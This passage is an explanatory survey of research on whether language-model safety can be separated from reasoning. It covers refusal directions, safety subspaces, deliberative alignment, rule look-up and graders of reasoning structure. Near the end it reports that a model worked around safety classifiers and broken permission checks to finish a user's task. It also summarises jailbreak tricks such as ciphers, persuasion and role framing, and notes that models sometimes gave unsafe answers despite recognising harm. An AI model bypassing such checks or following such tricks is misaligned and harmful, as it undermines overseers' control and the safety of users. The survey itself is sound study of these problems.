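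The strength of the penalty had no consistent effect either. The smaller model's rate of harmful answers was lowest, at 7.7%, with the weakest penalty (γ = 0.01). With γ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, the rate was 10.3%, 18.0%, 10.0%, 9.3% and 13.3%. If movement along this direction were the main cause of harmful answers, a stronger penalty should generally have reduced them more, at least up to a point. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of the variation.

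### A worked estimate

Young's formula turns these measurements into a rough estimate of the cost of safety. A cosine of −0.13 gives

τ = (−0.13)² ≈ 0.017 and √(1 − τ) ≈ 0.99

A developer who accepted no loss of reasoning ability could therefore still obtain about 99% of the largest possible safety gain. Ignoring reasoning would increase the safety gain by less than 1% and lower reasoning ability by 0.13B. On these figures, a slight correction to the direction of training would avoid nearly all of that loss. In the last layers of the larger model, however, the cosine is −0.75, which gives a τ of about 0.56, and only 66% of the safety gain can be obtained without reducing reasoning ability.

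The estimate is only illustrative. Young defines the capability direction as the one along which a capability improves fastest, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured the difference between two sets of solutions, and the two needn't match. The formula covers one layer and one capability, while a real update changes every layer and affects many abilities. It is also a first-order approximation, valid for small changes. Refusal may depend on a threshold, so that a modest shift turns a refusal into a harmful answer. That could be why harmful answers roughly doubled in models where the average cosine was close to zero.

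### Looking for a safety subspace in the weights

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They studied weights before activations. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version to get the total change made by chat and safety training. They then broke this change into directions, ranked them by size, and treated the largest as a candidate safety subspace. Several proposed defences assume such a subspace exists and try to protect it during later training.

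They then fine-tuned one copy of each chat model on mathematics problems and another on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay within the candidate subspace. The subspace contained the same share of both updates, and no more than a random subspace of equal size. A subspace specific to safety should contain more of the harmful update than of the mathematics update. The table shows how two of the models behaved when a quarter of the directions were kept. Harmfulness is an average rating from 1 to 5.

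| | Llama-3.2-1B: mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness | Llama-2-7B: mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 13% | 2.80 | 20% | 1.74 |
| Full update | 36% | 4.07 | 30% | 3.41 |
| Largest quarter of directions | 21% | 3.29 | 24% | 2.34 |
| Random quarter | 17% | 3.05 | 23% | 1.91 |

In the smaller model, the largest directions roughly doubled the effect of both updates compared with random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that any training has a strong effect along these directions. Their evidence is weaker for the larger model. Its largest directions increased mathematics accuracy by 4 points, compared with 3 for random ones, but increased harmfulness by 0.60, compared with 0.17 for random ones. Qwen2.5-7B shows a similar pattern. The subspace may therefore be partly specific to safety in the 7-billion-weight models, though the mathematics gains are too small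 for a precise comparison.

A second test used training data in which 20% of the examples were harmful. The researchers removed the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace, hoping to discard the harmful learning and keep the mathematics, but harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Compared with removing random directions, removing this part reduced mathematics accuracy more sharply and harmfulness at about the same rate.

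The researchers also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. Safety training and harmful training push refusal in opposite ways, so if they shared a safety subspace, their updates should overlap strongly. But the strongest overlap was between mathematics training and harmful training. When the researchers replaced the chat models with base models they had trained only on safe answers, the strongest overlap was between mathematics training and safety training. These base models are a poor test, because the training had hardly made them safe. Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat version scored 1.74.

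The results for activations were similar. The researchers recorded activations for 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The activations for the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics.

### How both results can hold

A model can have a direction that controls refusal without having a separate safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues compared large groups of directions, so a single important direction would barely affect their measure. For example, if two groups of 100 directions in a 2,048-dimensional space share exactly one direction and are otherwise at right angles, their overlap is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random groups of that size have an expected overlap of about 0.05, so the total would not reveal the shared direction even if it determined every refusal.

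Whether safety and reasoning appear separate can also depend on whether we compare weights or activations. The effect of a weight change on the activations depends on the input, so one update might make the model less likely to refuse a harmful request and improve its reasoning on an algebra problem. Mathematics training and harmful training could then change the weights in many of the same directions while changing the activations in different ones.

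Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction can control refusal in a particular model, but they doubt that it forms a stable unit that someone can protect while the rest of the model changes. Zhu and colleagues' penalty experiments give some support to that doubt. When they first penalised seven layers of the smaller model, movement in those layers almost stopped, but later layers moved as far as before, and the rate of harmful answers fell only from 20.3% to 18.7%. They had to penalise 14 layers to bring the rate down to 10%. In the larger model, five layers were enough, and extending the penalty to nine raised the rate from 11.3% to 19.3%. The mechanism behind refusal is evidently spread over several layers, and differently in each model.

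### Training around the overlap

A developer doesn't need a clean separation to benefit from partial independence. Gradient projection changes each safety update so that, to a first approximation, it leaves reasoning alone. If g is the safety update and c is a reasoning direction of length 1, the corrected update is

g′ = g − (g · c)c

It makes sense to apply the correction only when g · c is negative, because it then removes the part of the update that would have damaged reasoning. When g · c is positive, the correction removes an improvement instead. Sun and colleagues' SAVeR² works on this principle, but it also trains on reasoning problems, so its results don't show how much the projection contributed.

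In 2026, Niu and colleagues introduced a stricter method, null-space policy optimization (NSPO), which confines safety updates to directions at right angles to the activations that represent a set of capabilities. According to Young, it improved safety with a loss of less than 1% on most capability benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. Young attributes the exceptions to a larger overlap between those abilities and safety, but acknowledges that any theory based on angles could explain such results after the fact. The overlap with mathematical reasoning would be small going by the average cosine that Zhu and colleagues measured, but large going by the cosines in the last layers of their 7-billion-weight model.

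Projection protects only the capabilities that the developer thinks to include, and it blocks improvement to them as well as damage. This matters for requests such as the question about killing the lights, which a model has to understand before it can judge them. Safety training might improve this understanding, but a strict projection that held it fixed would prevent that.

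## Whether a model must reason well in order to be safe

A model that can't work out what "kill the lights" means will sometimes refuse a harmless question, however carefully its developer has protected the mechanism behind refusal. Cases like this suggest an argument that nobody can fully separate safety from reasoning:

1. Whether an answer would do harm depends on context, including what the words mean, who is likely to be asking and what the answer would let them do.
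2. Judging context takes reasoning.
3. So a model that reasons badly can't be reliably safe.

The argument that a model must reason well to be safe holds only if being safe includes answering harmless requests, because a model that refuses every request never gives harmful help and doesn't have to reason at all. The argument also depends on what "reasoning" means. It could mean understanding a request, which a model can do before it writes anything, or working through the request in a chain of thought. Judging context takes understanding, but experiments are needed to determine whether it also takes a chain of thought.

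### Millière's argument from conflicting norms

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière starts from the three norms that developers usually train into a model: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A request can bring these norms into conflict. In one of his examples, a student preparing for a school debate asks the model to argue for discrimination against people with red hair. Even if the student is telling the truth about the debate, helping conflicts with not writing hateful material.

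People can settle conflicts between duties by weighing one against another. Millière uses W. D. Ross's distinction between a prima facie duty, which counts in favour of an action but may give way to a stronger duty, and what someone ought to do all things considered. Keeping a promise is a prima facie duty, but the duty to prevent a serious accident outweighs it. Millière argues that training on human preferences gives a model no comparable ability. It reinforces a disposition to help and a disposition to refuse, and when a prompt triggers both, the wording determines which one prevails. Developers can train a model against each known attack, but a new framing may still succeed.

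He argues that genuine deliberation would require a model to detect conflicts between norms even in unfamiliar situations, judge how much each norm matters in context, resolve the conflict by weighing them, and act on the result. He found that DeepSeek's R1 often failed to do this. In the debate example, its chain of thought included the risk of reinforcing harmful stereotypes, but the model still wrote the speech. He concludes that being good at mathematics and programming doesn't automatically make a model good at weighing norms.

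One objection is that the model lacks common sense and doesn't notice that a story is absurd. Millière replies that plausible stories work too, and that models can identify the absurd ones when asked. Another objection is that people also fall for such tricks, as when a fraudster poses as a colleague with an urgent deadline. He answers that people are most vulnerable when haste or stress stops them from deliberating, and that training can make them more resistant.

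His examples fit his explanation but don't establish it. A handful of successful prompts shows that R1 can fail, but not how often, and he doesn't compare people and models on the same requests. The explanation is also hard to test, because a model that resisted every known attack might have learned to deliberate or might only have acquired a larger set of dispositions. The best way to tell would be to test the model on conflicts unlike any in its training.

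### Recognising harm without reasoning

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether refusal depends on reasoning by damaging the models' reasoning. They used chat models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families, each with 7 billion weights, and trained one set of probes to distinguish harmful from safe examples and another to distinguish true from false answers to reasoning problems. They then disabled the 10% of attention heads in the first 11 layers that were most informative about reasoning. The reasoning probes' accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, while the harm probes' accuracy stayed close to 100%.

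The reasoning probes started at only a little over 60% accuracy, so they had little accuracy to lose. But the result agrees with Yong and Bach's finding that reasoning models recognise harm almost perfectly. A model doesn't need to reason step by step to recognise a plainly harmful request. Hu and colleagues call this kind of safety superficial, although a person also recognises that a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful without reasoning step by step.

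Reasoning helped more when the harm was disguised. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on safety examples and attacked it with persuasion, unusual writing styles, codes and other languages. The attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time when the examples left out chains of thought and 7.6% when they included them. General ability was about the same in both cases.

In about 15% of the failures examined, the reasoning and the answer didn't match. Some responses contained correct reasoning but an unsafe answer, while others contained incorrect reasoning but a safe answer. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a Microsoft model, also warns that reasoning models can contradict their own chains of thought. Good reasoning therefore can't make a model safe if its answers don't follow from that reasoning.

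The Phi models, however, don't show a simple conflict between reasoning and safety. Microsoft included safety examples alongside science and code in Phi-4-reasoning's supervised fine-tuning, but used only mathematics in its reinforcement learning. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026), on a later model that accepts image input, gives defect rates of 1.4% on Microsoft's own text safety test and 4.5% on images. These figures don't show how reasoning training affected safety. That would require the same test on a matching model without reasoning training.

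### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI made reasoning about safety part of training with its o1 model in 2024. Earlier methods used written safety policies to label examples, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policies directly:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it safety-related requests together with the relevant policy text, and have it reason about the policy before answering.
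3. Use a reward model that can see the policy to filter the responses.
4. Remove the policy text from the requests and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns both the content of the policy and how to apply it.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores new answers against the policy.

People write the policies but don't have to write or label any responses. In one example, a user uses a simple letter-substitution cipher to encode a question about evading the police, and tells the model not to reveal the decoded text. The model decodes the question, identifies the trick, applies the policy and refuses. A model that couldn't decode the question would have no way to judge it.

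OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. Reducing both kinds of error matters because a developer can always reduce one by accepting more of the other. But o1 differed from GPT-4o in more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much reasoning about policies helped. Millière considers the method promising but incomplete. He points out that 28% of attacks on a standard jailbreak benchmark still succeeded against o1, and that attackers on a public testing site succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o.

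The method has since become standard at OpenAI. In October 2025 the company said that its main reasoning models learned safety policies this way, and safe completion builds on it. Academic groups have also used its central step, for instance to make STAR-1.

### Thinking longer about ambiguous requests

OpenAI didn't publish its full procedure. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) developed an open recipe called TARS and tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model. They first fine-tuned the model lightly on R1's reasoning about 1,000 harmful requests, stopping early so that its responses stayed varied. They then used reinforcement learning on a mix of harmful, harmless and ambiguous requests.

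The reward depends on whether the request is harmful. For harmful requests, a moderation system gives the answer a harm score for each of several categories. If the highest score is m, the reward is 1 when m is below 0.1 and 1 − m otherwise. For harmless and ambiguous requests, a different model scores how well the answer completes the task. A response that doesn't follow the required reasoning format gets 0 in either case.

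In an early run, Kim and colleagues trained a model only on harmful requests, using the safety reward. The model soon scored well, but its responses became much shorter and it began to refuse harmless requests. Refusing always earned the reward, so longer reasoning had no benefit. Adding harmless requests made longer reasoning useful, because the model lost reward when it refused them. This supports the argument against separating safety from reasoning if being safe includes being willing to help.

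The trained model's chains of thought averaged 290 tokens for requests for hate speech, 306 for help with crimes, 372 for potentially inappropriate topics and 457 for advice that may need a professional. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the model spending more thought on ambiguous requests. But its answers were also longer for advice (609 tokens) than for hate speech (165), so some of the extra thought may have gone into planning them. The lengths alone don't show that the extra thought improved the model's decisions.

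A better test compares TARS with the same reinforcement learning without chains of thought. TARS resisted more attacks at the same rate of over-refusal, so reasoning helped. But reinforcement learning without reasoning did better overall than supervised fine-tuning with reasoning when Kim and colleagues matched the amount of computation. The training method can therefore matter more for safety than whether the model writes out its reasoning.

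Some of the benefit of TARS also appeared before the model began to reason. The model's internal activity separated attack prompts from harmless but alarming ones more clearly than that of the model trained without reasoning. When an attack kept the chain of thought from ending properly, 84% of responses were still safe, compared with 93% when it did end properly. Reasoning practice may have improved the model's immediate recognition of harm, in which case a chain of thought could matter more during training than when the model answers.

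### How much reasoning is enough

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, varied the reasoning in the safety examples. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful questions disguised with various tricks, plus 100 answers to harmless questions. The responses contained R1's usual reasoning, R1's reasoning when told to refuse firmly, a short chain of thought, a template that checks the request against eight categories of harm, or no reasoning.

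The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each model, averaged over plain requests and two kinds of disguised requests. The last two columns are averages over the four models.

| Reasoning in the safety examples | R1-Distill-7B | R1-Distill-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-32B | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 2.0 | 64.8 |
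| R1's usual reasoning | 38.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 31.3 | 1.9 | 64.0 |
| R1's with firm instructions | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 62.7 |
| Short | 7.3 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 63.7 |
| Template | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| None | 63.3 | 34.7 | 1.3 | 26.7 | 4.8 | 56.0 |

Short and template reasoning made the models about as safe as long reasoning did, though the tests used only 50 harmful questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Removing the reasoning was much less effective in three of the models and had no effect on the smallest. Yet it made Qwen3-14B the safest of all, with less over-refusal than the other effective methods. However, Qwen3-14B's programming score fell from 63.9 to 25.9, and the largest R1-Distill model's MATH500 score fell from 92.2 to 52.2. Both drops resemble those DirectRefusal caused in the Safety Tax experiment.

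Long reasoning could make models less safe. R1's usual responses often rejected the harmful core of a request but hesitated over its framing, such as an instruction to play a character. Zhang and colleagues found that removing examples with any of the other faults they had identified didn't help, but also removing those with this hesitation cut successful attacks on the smallest model from 45% to 21%.

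These results count against the claim that safety requires *long* reasoning, but they leave the harder cases largely untested. The 50 questions were all clearly harmful underneath their disguises, so the model could judge them with a checklist once it had identified the subject. The template also had the highest average rate of over-refusal. When Zhang and colleagues left out the 100 harmless examples, the smallest model refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests, which suggests that the balance of the training data mattered more than reasoning length.

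### Which requests need reasoning

To refuse a plainly harmful request, a model usually only needs to recognize it and have a habit of refusing. Ordinary chat models can do this without any chain of thought. If a request is disguised, the model must work out what is really being asked, and even a short chain of thought helps considerably. With a harmless request that looks alarming, the model must at least understand the words correctly.

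The argument is most convincing for requests that require weighing one consideration against another, such as requests for technical information with both legitimate and harmful uses. A model that follows a fixed rule about the topic will either refuse too many people or help too many. But the experiments measure how models handle these requests least well, because researchers find it easier to build a test from questions that a model should clearly answer or clearly refuse.

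Reasoning well isn't enough to make a model handle any of these requests safely. R1 reasoned well enough to lead on mathematics but wrote the debate speech, and the models Yong and Bach studied recognised harm and then invented excuses for helping. Reasoning also can't supply missing facts. A model that reasons perfectly but sees only a question about a drug can't know whether a nurse or a distressed teenager wrote it.

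### Keeping the rules outside the model

If safety needs both rules and the ability to apply them, a developer might still be able to separate the two. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, gave Qwen3 models a separate document of 107 safety rules in 21 categories. The model decides during its reasoning whether to look up rules, reads any it retrieves and continues reasoning. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on examples of this process, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to sensitive but harmless ones.

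During reinforcement learning, the models tended to look up rules too often. Responses that used the document outnumbered the rest, so they dominated the updates even when they earned similar rewards. Wang and colleagues therefore weighted each response's advantage by

w_i = (G / N_i)^τ / (average of the same quantity over the group)

where G is the number of responses in the group, N_i is the number that made the same choice about looking up rules, and τ controls the strength of the correction. They also capped very large and small weights. If six of eight responses use the document and τ is 1, each of the six gets a weight of 0.67 and each of the other two gets 2. The two choices then have equal total weight.

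The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, in percentages. OR-Bench is a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, and the next column averages the other four over-refusal tests.

| | Safe answers | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Over-refusal, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9 | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| One-sentence safety reminder | 84.2 | 40.9 | 5.7 |
| STAR-1 training | 91.2 | 54.5 | 10.0 |
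| Rule look-up, no training | 96.6 | 71.7 | 10.5 |
| Rule look-up, fine-tuned | 97.2 | 43.8 | 7.8 |
| Rule look-up, then reinforcement learning | 99.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

The final model was much safer than the original and seldom refused harmless requests. Its low score on OR-Bench may understate how often it refuses such requests, because the training requests came from the same collection. On the other tests it refused slightly more often than the original. A model from the Qwen-Guard family both supplied the safety reward and judged the results.

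Putting the rules outside the model did not by itself prevent over-refusal. Before any training, the look-up system refused 71.7% of the OR-Bench requests, and Wang and colleagues observed that models given detailed rules matched harmless questions to prohibitions that didn't apply. Most of the reduction in over-refusal came with reinforcement learning, which taught the models to use the rules better.

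### A reasoner that accepts any policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard separates the rules further from training. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with about 20 and 120 billion weights, that classify text instead of answering users. A developer supplies a written policy and the text to judge, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model, which OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls "bring-your-own-policy". A gaming forum could write a policy to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site could write one to find fake reviews.

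The models are based on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI initially trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts applying a policy. In some recent launches, such safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power. Both open models beat the much larger GPT-5 Thinking in OpenAI's own tests, which counted a response as correct only if it classified the text correctly under several policies at once. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning is slow and uses a lot of computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on a particular risk.

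This nearly separates reasoning from values by definition. The training reward measures whether a verdict follows from a policy, not whether the policy is good. A censor could use the same design with a policy against criticising the government, and a model that applied policies better would then censor more effectively. However, the experts' verdicts do influence the result, because they teach the model how to interpret a policy where its wording is open to dispute.

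### One model, two levels of safeguard

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are general-purpose models with identical weights but different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable is available to the public and has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those areas, and only vetted people and organisations have direct access to it.

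The two products have the same underlying ability to reason, but one gives help that the other withholds. The safeguards in Fable 5, the June predecessor of Fable 5.1, passed some higher-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Opus 4.8 as lacking the reasoning ability to complete them. For those requests, the model with weaker reasoning was safer. External safeguards also make mistakes, and Anthropic says Fable 5.1's will block some harmless uses.

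The shared weights carry values because Anthropic trained them towards a written constitution, and Mythos 5.1 refuses many harmful requests itself. Although it outperformed Mythos 5 on most tests of ability, it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It handled these requests better when the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, included safety instructions. In rare cases, Anthropic also observed the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish a user's task. An external safeguard is therefore only partly independent of the model, since a capable reasoner with the wrong priorities might get past it.

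### The same question under two policies

Two invented policies give different rules for answering the question, "How much of this painkiller would be dangerous for an adult?" The first is for a hospital reference tool that only the hospital's pharmacists can use, and it permits answers about any dose, including toxic ones. The second is for a teenagers' study app. It permits general information about medicines but not about toxic doses, and it requires a referral to emergency help if anyone may have taken too much.

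A reasoner could use the same analysis under both policies. The user asks about a toxic dose without saying why, and might be a nurse, a worried relative or someone thinking of self-harm. A figure could help the nurse or the relative, but it could also help someone hurt themselves. The reasoner should therefore give the figure under the hospital policy, but under the study app's policy it should withhold the figure, explain where to get urgent advice and ask whether anyone has taken too much.

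The verdicts differ because the two policies are meant for different readers, so one person could sensibly write both without a change in values. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), a set of ready-made rules for gpt-oss-safeguard, is an example of policies for a particular audience. Values would explain the difference if two people wrote policies for the same teenagers, and one gave more weight to open information while the other gave more weight to preventing self-harm.

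Neither policy settles every case. If a student asks why an overdose damages the liver, the reasoner must decide how much detail counts as general information. If a girl writes that her brother swallowed some tablets an hour ago and asks whether that many is dangerous, the ban on stating toxic doses could conflict with the need to warn her clearly. The reasoner must also decide how much evidence is enough to conclude that someone *may* have taken too much, and that threshold depends on values. A developer can add clauses to cover these cases, but each new clause also needs interpretation and may conflict with another.

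## What it takes to train the structure of reasoning directly

No written policy settles every case, so a developer may prefer to teach a model to deliberate well and let it work out the hard cases itself. Rewarding correct answers teaches this only indirectly. To train the structure of reasoning directly, the developer would have to score how the steps of an argument depend on, check and revise one another. This would require splitting a chain of thought into steps, recording how they relate, deciding what counts as a fault, labeling many examples, and turning the labels into training data or a reward.

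### A five-step argument, scored by hand

Suppose a lamp won't light, and a model writes the argument in the third column of the table. The last column keeps the argument's form but changes its subject to a thief with a stolen bank card.

| Step | Role | The lamp | The stolen card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets out the alternatives | The lamp won't light, so either the bulb or the lamp's socket is faulty. | The shop's card reader refused the card, so either the card is blocked or the reader is faulty. |
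| 2 | States a rule | A faulty bulb stays dark in any socket. | Every reader refuses a blocked card. |
| 3 | Draws a conclusion from steps 1 and 2 | The bulb stayed dark in the hall socket, so the bulb is faulty. | A reader in another shop refused the card, so the card is blocked. |
| 4 | Checks step 3 | But the hall socket may be faulty too. | But that reader may be faulty too. |
| 5 | Revises step 3, using step 1 | A new bulb lights in the lamp, so its socket works and the old bulb was faulty. | A second stolen card works in the first shop, so its reader works and the first card is blocked. |

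Three kinds of fault can spoil an argument like this:

- An unsupported step is a conclusion that neither an observation nor the earlier steps justify.
- A dropped alternative is a possibility or doubt that the argument raises and then ignores.
- Circular support occurs when a step rests on itself, directly or through other steps.

A scoring rule invented for this example gives one mark for each step without a fault and one for each alternative or doubt that the argument deals with. The score is the share of available marks earned. The lamp argument has five steps and raises two doubts, one about the lamp's socket and one about the hall socket. Step 3 is premature, but the new bulb in step 5 supplies the missing evidence. It shows that the lamp's socket works, and the conclusion no longer depends on the hall socket. The argument gets 7 out of 7.

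If the model had stopped after step 3, it would have given the same correct answer. But step 3 depends on the hall socket working, and the model would never have tested the lamp's own socket. This shorter argument gets 2 marks out of 4. A reward for correct answers would be the same for both versions, while a reward for structure would be higher for the full one.

Now suppose step 5 read, "The hall socket must work, because the bulb is faulty." The reasoning would be circular, because the case against the bulb depends on the hall socket working. Steps 3 and 5 would both lose their marks and both doubts would remain, for a score of 3 out of 7.

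The thief's argument also gets 7 out of 7. A magician would get the same score for arguing that a rain spell failed because of either the words or the candle, and that the words were to blame because new words with the same candle brought rain. A grader that looks only at form would reward all three arguments equally, whether or not their premises are true or their aims are good.

Such a grader can ignore a model's aims, but it must assess what the reasoning means. Detecting that step 3 makes an unstated assumption about the hall socket requires knowledge of how bulbs and sockets work. A grader that checked only for words like "so" and "because" would give full marks to nonsense with those words in the right places.

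### Splitting and labelling a chain of thought

A chain of thought may run to dozens of pages, so developers usually have a language model label the steps. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) includes instructions for a model to assign each step exactly one type. A step counts as verification if it checks an existing result against a known condition. It counts as backtracking only if it abandons a failed approach for another, so moving on to the next calculation doesn't qualify. Other types include setting a subgoal and working backwards from the goal. The labels don't show which earlier step each step acts on, and a poor check gets the same label as a good one.

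Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, recorded some of the relations as well. Their tool, LCoT2Tree, uses a language model to turn a chain of thought into a tree:

1. Summarise the chain as a numbered list of main steps.
2. Split the full text into fragments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
3. Match each fragment to one or more of the main steps.
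4. Label each fragment as continuing from the previous one, exploring, backtracking or verifying.
5. Join the fragments into a tree, with a new branch wherever the chain returns to an earlier step.

The tool arranges fragments in a tree, where each has at most one parent, so it can't show that a conclusion depends on two separate findings or that an argument is circular.

A dependency graph records more fully which steps support which. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) built such graphs for arithmetic. Each calculation, such as 12 + 8 = 20, is a point with arrows to the later calculations that use its result. Two solutions have the same content if they contain the same calculations with the same values and dependencies, however many words they use.

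This method doesn't work for ordinary prose, so Wang and Reid also used language models as judges. On school mathematics problems, two judges agreed 88% of the time about whether a rewritten solution kept the original reasoning. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59. For another pair of judges, on three tasks without arithmetic, kappa was only 0.29. One of these judges accepted 90% to 95% of the rewrites, and the other accepted 60% to 76%. Deciding whether an argument has ignored an alternative is probably harder than comparing two versions of one solution, so labels for structure may be even less reliable.

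### Demonstrations

The simplest use of labels is to choose or edit examples for supervised fine-tuning. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of the examples matter. The researchers collected 4,618 correct mathematics solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. They damaged the solutions in various ways and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

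Training on undamaged solutions raised the model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training on the same number of solutions with wrong final answers raised it to 63.1%, which is 3.2 points lower. Three problems on AIME24 account for about three-quarters of that difference, so it could be mostly luck. Accuracy was 63.0% when all the keywords associated with reflection, such as "wait", were removed from the solutions, and 62.0% when 70% of the digits were replaced with random ones.

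Disrupting the order and connection of steps reduced accuracy more. The table shows average accuracy when the researchers shuffled steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other solutions.

| Share of steps damaged | Shuffled | Deleted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| Two-thirds | 57.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 |
| All | 56.1 | 49.5 | 44.5 |

Training on fully shuffled solutions did not improve the model. It learned the words used in careful reasoning but not how the steps relate to each other. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. The model trained on steps borrowed from other solutions sometimes wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

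The results of Li and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that structure matters and content hardly does. Damaging a third of the steps lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as wrong answers did. The worst result came from damage to content, when the researchers randomised every digit and accuracy fell to 2.7%. Random digits also break the connection between steps, because a result from one calculation normally reappears in the next. The model may also have learned to give random answers, as the researchers don't say that they left the final answers intact.

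A wrong final answer is also mild damage, since a solution can be sound until its last step, as in the off-by-one example from *CAPO*.

### Habits of reasoning

Examples can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) investigated why the same reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. The models were trained on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

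Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its work and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model sometimes produces, so Gandhi and colleagues suspected Llama lacked the necessary behaviours. They studied verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal.

To test this, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen habits, and briefly fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. Llama then did about as well as Qwen, even when all the example solutions were wrong. When the examples contained an equal length of placeholder tokens instead of reasoning, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so practice at writing more text doesn't explain the improvement.

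A further experiment taught the habits through text less specific to the game. The researchers selected web pages about mathematics that were either rich in the four habits or nearly free of them, and had a model rewrite both sets in the same format. Llama matched Qwen after further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rich set, followed by the usual reinforcement learning. Training on the other set produced little improvement.

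In these experiments, structure means how often certain kinds of step appear, so a check counts whether or not it catches an error. The most useful habits may also depend on the task. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened the other two, which makes sense for a game that rewards trying many combinations.

Counting how often a model's output shows certain reasoning habits can also miss reasoning that the model no longer puts into words. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing that a result was too high and just tried another combination. A reward for explicit verification would have penalised that change, even though the model was still searching for the right answer.

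### Scores for steps and whole arguments

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The standard early example is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI. People labelled the steps of mathematics solutions, and a reward model trained on those labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. More recent methods replace the human labels with a language model's judgements. *CAPO*, for instance, uses a general-purpose model to find the faulty steps so that training can penalise them specifically.

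Scoring steps separately is not the same as scoring structure. One common method multiplies the step scores:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a process reward model gives the premature conclusion in step 3 of the lamp argument a score of 0.4 and every other step a score of 1, and the step scores are multiplied. The full argument scores 0.4, and so does the version that stops after step 3, so the model gets no credit for finding and repairing the gap. Multiplication also penalises length, since 100 steps that score 0.99 each have a product of 0.37.

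Another language model can act as a judge and score the argument as a whole, using a rubric with questions such as "Does it deal with every alternative it raises?" This works for prose as well as mathematics, but the judge's preferences can affect the scores. Although Wang and Reid intended their concise and wordy rewrites to contain the same reasoning, their main judge accepted the wordy ones more often, by 2 to 34 percentage points. An algorithmic check tended to favor the concise ones.

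Such a preference matters in reinforcement learning that compares several responses to one problem, as GRPO does. A judge that gave longer explanations higher scores would train the model to write them, whereas raising every response's score by the same amount would not change their ranking.

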